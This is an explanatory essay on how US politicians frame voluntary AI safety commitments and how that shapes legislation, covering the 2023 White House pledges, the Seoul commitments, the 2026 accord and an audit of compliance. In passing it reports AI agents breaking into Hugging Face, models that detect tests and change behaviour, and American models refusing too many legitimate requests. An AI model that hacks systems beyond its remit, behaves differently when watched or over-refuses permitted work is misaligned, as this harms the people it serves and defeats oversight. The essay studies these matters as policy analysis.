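# How politicians frame voluntary AI safety commitments and how this shapes legislation

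## What the voluntary commitments say and how far companies have kept them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to take safety measures that no law requires. Governments have relied on such promises in artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2023, when President Joe Biden's White House announced that seven companies would test their most powerful new models for dangers before releasing them. Companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and several wrote their own safety policies. In 2026 the main American developers agreed to let the US government examine new models before release. On 29 September that year, President Donald Trump and six AI and chip executives signed a short accord on safety controls. Most of these promises come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

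Some elected officials present the voluntary commitments as a first step towards law, some as a replacement for law, and some as proof that only a law will work. Each description rests on a factual claim about the commitments, such as that they are specific enough to turn into a statute or that companies keep them without one. Anyone can partly check these claims against the documents and the companies' conduct.

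### What sets a promise apart from a law

The difference is clearest when a company breaks its word. A statute such as the European Union's AI Act binds every company within its scope, including those that lobbied against it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Under a licence condition, a company may not sell its product until an authority has approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical devices that contain AI roughly like this. The maker must first show evidence that the device is safe and effective, and the agency can later order a recall or withdraw its approval. A company can choose whether to sign a contract, but if it signs and then fails to deliver, the other party can sue. For example, if a federal agency bought an AI model on condition that the developer test it for certain risks, a developer that skipped the tests would be in breach.

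Nobody can legally force a company to keep a voluntary commitment. The company can word it loosely, keep half of it or drop it, and risks only embarrassment and the anger of the politician who announced it. American consumer law offers a limited check. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a flatly false claim about safety testing might count as deception, though a vague promise is much harder to prove false.

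Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how voluntary commitments fall short. A company may decline to join, join and do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Even a willing company may struggle if a measure works only when its suppliers and competitors also act. The announcement can also lead the public to believe that a company has changed its conduct when it has not. They also see advantages, since companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk, and follow the same practices across countries with different legal systems.

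In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies Mark Bovens's test of accountability to AI. Under this test, somebody must be able to see what a company does (information), make it justify itself before a competent body (debate), and impose consequences if the justification is poor (judgement). Rost considers the FDA able to do all three to a device maker. Rost also compares six ways of governing AI, including the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost concedes that these commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six, but includes them because they govern the most capable existing systems.

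### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen. Under three headings, safety, security and trust, the signatories made eight promises:

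- to attack their own models in search of faults, a practice known as red-teaming, with both staff and outsiders, looking at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, loss of control over autonomous systems and harm to society;
- to share information with governments and with one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against outside thieves and disloyal staff;
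- to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- to develop watermarks or other proofs of origin for sound and images that AI has generated;
- to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
- to carry out research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
- to put AI to work on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and to help students and workers adapt.

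The commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than existing ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The July text described these as models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and listed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company like Adobe might never build such a model, and would then have promised nothing. When the second group of companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced.

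Another clause matters more for the politics. Wang and colleagues report that the companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The 2023 promises were therefore meant to be temporary. The Biden White House described them in similar terms, calling them "a critical step toward developing responsible AI" while its staff worked on an executive order, a presidential directive to federal agencies, that placed mandatory duties on some companies. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

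### Seoul and the companies' own safety frameworks

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This was a wider group than had signed the White House commitments. It included Elon Musk's xAI and China's Zhipu AI alongside Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The signatories agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. According to Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, they also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The eight White House commitments of 2023 included no such promise.

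As written, this is the strongest public promise any of these companies has made to a government, but the company decides what counts as sufficient.

A developer's safety framework is its written policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when one proves dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework shortly before the Seoul summit. All three follow much the same steps. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and decides what evidence would show that a model has that capability or is close to it. Then it lists the safeguards it will put in place before going further with such a model.

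Decisions of this kind can cost a company a lot of money, but companies sometimes stop without a legal order. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". However, a framework alone doesn't give any outsider the power to make a company comply. The developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests, reads the results and can revise the policy when it becomes inconvenient. Some US states have since made parts of this process a legal duty.

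### Early access for the government, on secret terms

The next instrument began as an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) says the order calls on the federal government to work with the private sector to harden information systems and protect American technology from theft. The order's most contested part concerned access to new models before release. The trade site PPC Land pointed out that this part had the same reasoning as the safety review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, namely that the government should be able to look at powerful models before the public gets them.

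The signed order is softer than the draft that Politico published on 22 May, allowing a review window of 30 days instead of 90. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off a signing event with technology executives in May because he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He later signed the order without a ceremony. PPC Land, citing Craig McDonogh of Ethicore Advisors, attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

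The order described a voluntary collaboration, but it may not have felt voluntary to the companies, because the government had other tools and had used them. In June it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security, according to Fortune (2026). Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Each company knew what had happened to Anthropic by the time the White House presented a general framework, so any promises they made under it were not entirely voluntary, though they were not licence conditions either.

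That meeting took place on 4 August, and attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement. The administration then declined to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or what thresholds determine this (Fortune, 2026).

Because the agreement's text is secret, voters, journalists and members of Congress without access to it cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Officials may still learn a great deal about the models, and they can ask hard questions. Smaller AI developers have a more practical complaint, since they cannot tell whether the thresholds will one day apply to them.

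### The accord of 29 September 2026

The most recent commitment, and the one that a president has signed himself, goes by two names. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls it the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day.

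Six executives signed alongside Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the original seven of 2023, do not appear on the list. The document runs to one page, or two with the page of signatures. In it the companies committed themselves to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives in this order:

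1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The wording that drew most notice came after several companies had disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents: the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.
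2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes the problems that come to light.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that the company acts on them.

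The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

Large companies arrange their financial controls in a similar way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee over both. But outside accountants work from standards that took generations to develop, and frontier AI has no equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal regulation relied on methods that nobody had yet developed. An auditor hired under the accord faces the same problem. Rost adds that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour during it, so even full access to their weights and training logs is not enough to establish how they will behave outside it.

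Rost offers two explanations for the weakness of voluntary schemes, and they affect how much a law could add. Companies may have designed the schemes to be weak, in which case a statute with an inspector and a fine would help a great deal. It may also be that overseers cannot keep up with what they oversee, and a statute that required the same audits would then have many of the same problems. Both explanations could easily be true, and Rost admits that a sample of six cannot distinguish between them.

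The accord's only sentence on later legislation, quoted by NPR, is cautious: eventually it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The signatories committed themselves to the four steps regardless. In 2023, the companies were to keep their promises until regulation arrived, wording that more or less assumed it would. The accord treats regulation only as a possibility and gives no date, so politicians can quote the sentence whether or not they want a law.

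The agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and Duball likewise found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also told reporters that he would soon name someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people might watch over the whole enterprise, but neither idea is among the four steps. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a path towards self-regulation that still leaves questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define their own oversight.

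NPR noted that the companies had already promised some of the accord's measures or were already taking them in some form. Outside testing, for example, goes back to the red-teaming promise of 2023. But red teams probe a model, while the accord's auditor has the broader job of examining the company's system for controlling its models. The board committee has no counterpart among the eight earlier promises. Public reporting was promised in 2023 but is not one of the accord's four steps, under which the auditors' reports go to the company's own directors.

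### How far companies kept the promises of 2023

The accord is too recent to judge by results, and secrecy prevents outsiders from scrutinizing the August framework. Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford have audited companies' compliance with the 2023 commitments.

The commitments mix specific actions with general statements of purpose, and they do not define how much a company must do to meet them. The researchers therefore split the text into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt that they could score as yes or no. The promise to prioritise research on societal risks became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. The researchers scored 16 companies on all 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in total.

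A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted only material the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and pages offering rewards for reported bugs. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. After searching by hand, they used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, about what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, and then reviewed the sources it returned.

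The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. If every indicator counts equally, OpenAI passed about 25 of the 30 and Apple about four. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

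Neither pattern proves much about the companies' sincerity. The forum's members are mostly the largest developers, which have the most staff to document their work. Membership itself probably also raised their scores, since two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

The weakest area by far was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the developer puts around it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Each company was scored on three indicators, so the average amounts to eight passes out of 48, all by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

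The 17% result is solid evidence of how little the companies disclose about protecting their model weights, but outsiders can't tell from it how secure the weights are. A company that guards its weights well and publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company that leaves them unguarded. Companies may stay silent because describing their defences against insiders would help those insiders, or because reports they share privately with a government are confidential. Apart from the promise on public reporting, they never committed to disclosing what they were doing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that promises made so publicly deserve public evidence. They also note that the weights promise is a poor fit for several signatories that largely do not develop models.

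The overall scores also favor disclosure, since seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and three cover the security of model weights. If all indicators count equally, a company could fail every security indicator and still score 90%.

The audit may also have erred in the companies' favour, because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts. A company that described a sound testing process but rushed it would pass. According to Duball, The New York Times used internal emails to report in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, and that staff had raised concerns months before the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The audit's rules would have excluded such leaked evidence even if the dates had matched.

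The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do this kind of testing. A company may therefore pass the red-teaming indicators because it was already doing the work, not because it made a promise. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require comparing each company's practices before and after it signed, or comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and the audit does neither.

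The scores make it harder for politicians to argue either that companies can police themselves or that their promises were empty. A year and a half after the first signatures, the average signatory could show evidence for only about half of what it had promised. But OpenAI scored 83%, and on six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments' design, because nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises or tell the public about progress. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence needed to show it has been met, that governments tailor them to particular kinds of company, and that outsiders be able to verify them, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing. The 2026 accord does fairly poorly by these standards. It is more concrete than its predecessor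 in that it provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, but a chipmaker signed the same four steps as the model developers, and the audit reports stay inside the company. The four steps do not include a six-month report, which would be due at the end of March 2027.

### Terms for the political argument

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some considerations over others and so suggests a judgement or a remedy. On the day of the accord, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", a frame that stresses their diligence and makes a law sound unnecessary.

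Voters also respond to which politician or party holds a position, apart from the reasons given for it. This signal is called a party cue. For example, a Republican who approves of the accord because Trump signed it, without knowing what the four steps are, is following a party cue.

Forestalling means lowering the chance of a law by acting voluntarily first. A frontier developer would be forestalling if it hired an outside auditor hoping that Congress would then see less need for a bill on audits. Economists often call this "preemption", which is easily confused with federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Members of Congress have proposed federal preemption of state AI rules.

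Codification means writing into law what companies have already promised to do. For example, Congress could require every frontier developer to set up the board committee that the accord describes. A single bill could combine codification with federal preemption by making the four steps compulsory and forbidding states to require anything more.

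## What elected officials say about voluntary commitments

Since 2023, American officials have framed voluntary commitments in roughly five ways. The frames differ on what the promises are worth and what should happen next.

| Frame | Claim about the promises | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| A first step | They are useful but incomplete | Laws that build on them |
| A sufficient substitute | Companies are controlling the risks themselves | No new law, or none for now |
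| A conflict of interest | Companies will put profit first when safety gets expensive | Standards that a regulator can enforce |
| A request where a duty is needed | Careful companies will comply and others can refuse | The same measures as legal duties |
| A stopgap | Governments are too slow for the present danger | A verified pact now, and laws as well |

The frames describe individual statements, and one politician may use several. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has praised voluntary testing, asked companies for further promises and proposed a law to make testing compulsory. Selected quotations can't show how common each frame is. To measure that, researchers would need to collect every statement in a defined body of text, such as the Congressional Record, and have several readers classify each one by the same rules.

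### A first step towards law

President Biden presented the 2023 commitments as a step toward regulation. On 21 July 2023, with the leaders of the seven companies in the room, he called the commitments "real", "concrete" and "a promising step". According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he added that managing the risk from AI would "require some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He said he would take more executive action in the following weeks and work with both parties on legislation.

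Biden also made the promises sound firmer than they were. He said the companies had "an obligation" to make sure their technology was safe before releasing it, and "a duty to earn the people's trust", although no law imposed either. Three years later, Trump similarly called the 2026 accord "morally binding".

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the heads of the seven companies on 16 August 2023. Warner (2023) applauded the companies for signing and said that the commitments could "materially reduce" a range of risks. But he objected that they covered only the companies' most advanced models, since less capable models had more users and so could produce "the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise". He asked the companies to extend all their commitments to less capable models and to make new promises to consumers, including measures to stop people from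 using AI to create intimate images of others without consent. He wrote that responsibility "ultimately lies with Congress" and that the extra promises were for the interim.

Warner also wrote to six companies that had not signed: Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. He asked whether they already followed the practices in the commitments and whether they would say so publicly, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments*. Apple, Scale AI and Stability AI later signed, but the White House was also gathering signatures, so Warner's letters may have had little influence on their decisions.

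Several other senators welcomed the commitments that July but also called for a law. Axios reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called them "a sound start, but unspecific & voluntary", and that Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said it was good to see them "but congressional action is needed". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, also expected a law but disagreed with Blumenthal about how strict it should be. He wanted Congress to bring a "light touch regulatory initiative" to AI and expected legislation to come out of the Senate within six months, according to Nextgov's *Biden* (2023).

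The frame was still in use on the day of the 2026 accord. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said the White House meeting was about "getting the process started". In Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he suggested bringing the industry together to find out which "self-imposed regs" companies thought they could operate within. Some form of certification might follow, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. This was weaker than Biden's request for promises first and then laws that went beyond them, because Tillis would start with rules the companies had already said they could accept.

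Politicians can call voluntary commitments a first step without saying when the second is due, as Biden did in 2023. Like the accord's sentence on codification, the phrase suits both politicians who want a law and those who would rather avoid one, and their statements will look alike for a year or two. Warner's letters are better evidence of intent than most, because he listed what was missing from the commitments and said who was responsible for supplying it.

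### A sufficient substitute

On 29 September 2026 reporters asked Trump why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he had already praised their "self-policing" and also said that the companies would be "policing each other". The accord gives little support to the last remark, since it provides for regular meetings between the companies but gives none of them power over another. NPR reported that earlier that day Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

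Standing outside the White House, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called the accord a "statement of principles" on behalf of the industry and praised its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". He said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and go on deliberating, but Roll Call noted that he did not commit to any legislation. Johnson did not claim that a law would never be needed, but his focus on what the companies had agreed to do, rather than on what a bill should contain, suggests that Congress can wait.

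Trump says that companies can police themselves, but his administration has not relied on trust alone. Its export controls on Anthropic's models showed that it can intervene without a new law. A member of Congress who makes the same argument has no such power. Trump's June 2026 executive order rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* pointed out, although some of his officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI".

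Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has a less clear position on voluntary commitments. According to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, he called standards a "code word for regulation" at a hearing in May 2025, which could imply that companies should decide for themselves. By the day of the accord, however, he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. He blocked Warner's separate bill, objecting that it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department. He said that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". A politician can object to a particular law and to state laws without thinking that voluntary promises are enough.

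### A conflict of interest

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor of Warner's bill, spoke on the Senate floor on the day of the accord. He asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their listings instead. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) He called for mandatory standards.

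Schatz said he was not asking whether to trust any individual chief executive or board, so Trump's answer about "outstanding people" does not address Schatz's point. Even an honest executive may find it hard to delay a launch for another month of tests when the company's shares are about to go on sale.

Schatz's point about listings applies less to Google, Meta and Nvidia, which went public long ago, but his point about shareholder profit applies to all the signatories. In May 2025 he had already asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether the industry could regulate itself. Altman replied that some policy was good "but it's easy for it to go too far", according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

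Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, made a related argument in June 2023, a month before the first commitments. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that companies might not add guardrails on their own, "certainly if their competitors are not required to insert them ...". This could happen even if no company is greedy. Suppose two developers would both like to spend two months testing a new model. If either can skip the tests and launch first, each has a reason to skip them, even though both would accept a rule that made everyone wait. On this view, a law would protect careful companies as well as the public.

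Republicans have made the charge too. In October 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri said that under the existing regime "the corporations do whatever they want" and that workers and other individuals were the ones in danger, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

OpenAI's record partly supports both sides. It halted a model's rollout the day before the accord, which is hard to explain if commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns, but its executives had reportedly pressed for faster testing earlier. Schatz's argument for an outside rule still stands if commercial pressure does so only occasionally, as long as the model in question is dangerous enough.

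### A request where a duty is needed

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, responded to Trump's executive order on 2 June 2026, the day it came out. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he called the order "a step in the right direction" but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He said developers must share dangerous models with the government and operators of critical infrastructure before release, through a process that could not be bureaucratic but "shouldn't be optional". The statement is unusually generous to the industry. Gottheimer cited Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model as proof that "good actors" would work quickly with the government to protect vulnerable organisations, but he worried about everyone else because "there are bad actors out there".

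Critics who cite a conflict of interest doubt even the companies that have signed voluntary commitments. Gottheimer's case for a law doesn't depend on distrusting those companies, because voluntary commitments cover only the companies that choose to make them. One response is that so few companies can build frontier models that a voluntary agreement could include them all. This response is weaker now than it was in 2023 because other developers are catching up, and a company that agrees this year can change its mind next year.

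Hawley used the same frame about an order from a president of his own party. He supported the order as a safety measure and then said, "I would go farther", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He wanted Congress to pass a bill he had introduced with Blumenthal that would make the reporting and monitoring mandatory. On 29 September, as Trump and the executives were signing the accord, The Washington Post published an op-ed in which Hawley called, on national security grounds, for mandatory testing before deployment. He also said he would introduce a bill on AI firms' liability. Liability could require a company to pay for harm its model caused even if the company had passed every test.

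In an earlier op-ed, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) argued that the federal government had a responsibility to make AI work for Americans, covering jobs and data centres as well as safety. The policy analyst Jessica Melugin answered him in Morning Answer Chicago's *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*. She pointed out that Anthropic, though not legally required to, had given about two hundred organisations early access to a model so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. In her view, companies have moral and commercial reasons to behave responsibly, and these align with the public interest more than Hawley suggests. She and Gottheimer were apparently looking at much the same conduct by the same company. Melugin took it as a sign of how the industry's incentives work, while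 Gottheimer took it as the behaviour of one good actor, and a single case can't settle which of them is right.

Some Democrats want a statute for a different reason, which is that a voluntary scheme puts no limits on the government. In his office's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner praised the June order's plan to test models "on a collaborative basis" and noted that the Biden administration had proposed the same thing. But he said he would watch for signs that officials were using the new partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products for partisan ends.

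Warner and four other Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff) took this further on 4 August, the day the White House presented its framework to the companies. In a letter reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), they wrote that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". They asked which legal authority officials would use to restrict a model, which agencies would decide, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. Published rules on these points would protect developers, so even a company that dislikes regulation might prefer them to a phone call from the Commerce Department.

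### A stopgap while legislatures catch up

In 2026, California senator Scott Wiener, New York Assembly member Alex Bores and Illinois representative Daniel Didech asked for a new voluntary pact. All three were state legislators who had already passed AI safety laws. They wrote after reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and as OpenAI was unveiling its GPT-6 Astra model. They said the agents' behaviour should serve as "a warning shot to us all".

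They called on the leading developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, under which the companies would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. The companies would negotiate the terms, and independent third parties would verify compliance. The Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* stressed that the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action. It was meant to make the companies act at once while governments worked to catch up. State senators Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois also signed the letter.

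The proposal resembles Biden's first step, the 2023 commitments, but these legislators had already passed law and didn't need a promise to get started. They asked the companies for something they apparently thought no government could deliver in time. They also asked for outside verification from the start, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

Schumer's point about competitors applies fairly strongly to their pact. A company that slowed down while a rival carried on would fall behind without protecting anyone. The pact therefore depends on nearly every leading developer joining and staying in, and verification can reveal that a company has broken its word but can't force it to return. This may be why the three legislators insisted that they still wanted laws.

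### The case for relying on voluntary measures

The simplest argument for voluntary commitments is that they take effect quickly. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, described the 2023 commitments as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for laws, and Biden said that the companies would implement them immediately. Congress has been slower. On the day six executives signed the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop, and Cruz objected. Even Schatz was prepared to wait until the session after the November election unless a "catastrophic event" came first.

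Seventeen months after the first companies signed, however, the average company could show public evidence for only about half of what it had promised. Critics also worry that voluntary promises can delay legislation. Warner told the Senate in July 2026 that Congress had "largely stood on the sidelines" as social media changed the country, and had waited until the problems were obvious, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). In 2023, Axios described a pattern in which lawmakers debate a bill, technology companies make a new promise, and the bill dies. This was a reporter's summary of recent history, not a test of cause and effect, and the same article also blamed party disputes and lobbying.

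Defenders of voluntary measures also say that a company can change its own rules in a week, whereas a statute may last for decades. Because the technology changes every few months, a legislator could easily require a test that is useless by the time the law takes effect. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia said the consequences of incidents such as the recent break-ins will grow as models improve.

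A law does not have to fix every detail, however. Congress could require testing and let an agency update the tests. Warner's agenda of July 2026 combined mandatory testing for the most advanced models with a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. He took the idea for the reporting system from aviation, where, he said, companies are encouraged to report problems and learn from them before they become disasters. The reasoning is that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment, which is one of the better arguments for a voluntary measure. But the bill Warner brought to the floor in September would have made incident reports compulsory.

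Companies also know more about their models than legislators do. Schumer acknowledged this in 2023 when he said that AI was "not like labor or healthcare or defense", where Congress had a long history. At the May 2025 hearing, Altman suggested that the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails on its own, IAPP reported. The government can learn some of what it needs to know only if companies are willing to talk. In a letter to Biden dated 24 July 2023, Warner wrote that leading developers had confided that they wouldn't know how best to report suspected intrusions or foreign misuse of their tools (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation*, 2023).

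A company can know a great deal about a model and still be unable to control it. In December 2025 Schatz and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, wrote to eight companies about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. The senators argued that if companies struggled with "relatively well-understood risks", people should worry about how they would manage more complex ones. The argument is fair but limited, because making chatbots safe for children and preventing the theft of a frontier model require different kinds of expertise, and a company could be bad at one and good at the other. A second reply is that a company can use its expertise to judge how much risk remains after testing, but whether the public should bear that risk is a political question.

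Trump's main argument has been competition with China, which was also his reason for postponing the executive order in May 2026. On the day of the accord, he said that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". Cruz described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. They argue that if a rule delays American companies by six months, China will use that time, and the world may end up relying on models built under a hostile government.

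Gottheimer answered that "we can beat China, while protecting Americans", but did not explain how. The five Democratic senators gave a fuller argument. They wrote that customers choose models they can count on, and that if the American government can withdraw a model without notice under secret rules, companies at home and abroad will hedge by adopting Chinese ones. As evidence, they cited a Chinese developer's share price, which had roughly doubled after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, and Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because American models refused too many of its requests.

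Neither example proves much about statutes. A share price reflects investors' expectations, and it may have risen for other reasons. The refusals came from the American companies' own safeguards, although the senators suspected that uncertainty about what the government wanted had made developers overcautious. The letter does show that concern about China can be a reason for a clear law as easily as for no law. The disagreement is over whether delay or unpredictability would harm American companies more, and slogans about winning the race don't help answer that.

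### The charge that rules favour incumbents

Some opponents of regulation say that binding rules would help the companies they are supposed to restrain. Safety tests, audits and lawyers cost a large developer a small share of its budget, but the same expense could put a start-up out of business. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, is the best-known proponent of this argument in AI. He has never held elected office, but he may have considerable influence on politicians. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump dropped the May draft of the executive order just after Sacks reportedly raised objections.

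Some evidence supports the charge that regulation favours incumbents. Axios reported in July 2023 that most AI companies had accepted that some regulation was inevitable and were talking to lawmakers early so that their ideas would count. Altman had asked Congress for regulation that spring. But if rules reliably favoured incumbents, the incumbents should keep asking for them. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, records that two years later Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. Large companies probably like some rules and dislike others.

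Legislators can also reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them, and Warner's September bill placed its main duties on frontier developers. Such a threshold protects a start-up until it grows large enough to compete at the frontier, when it must take on the costs all at once.

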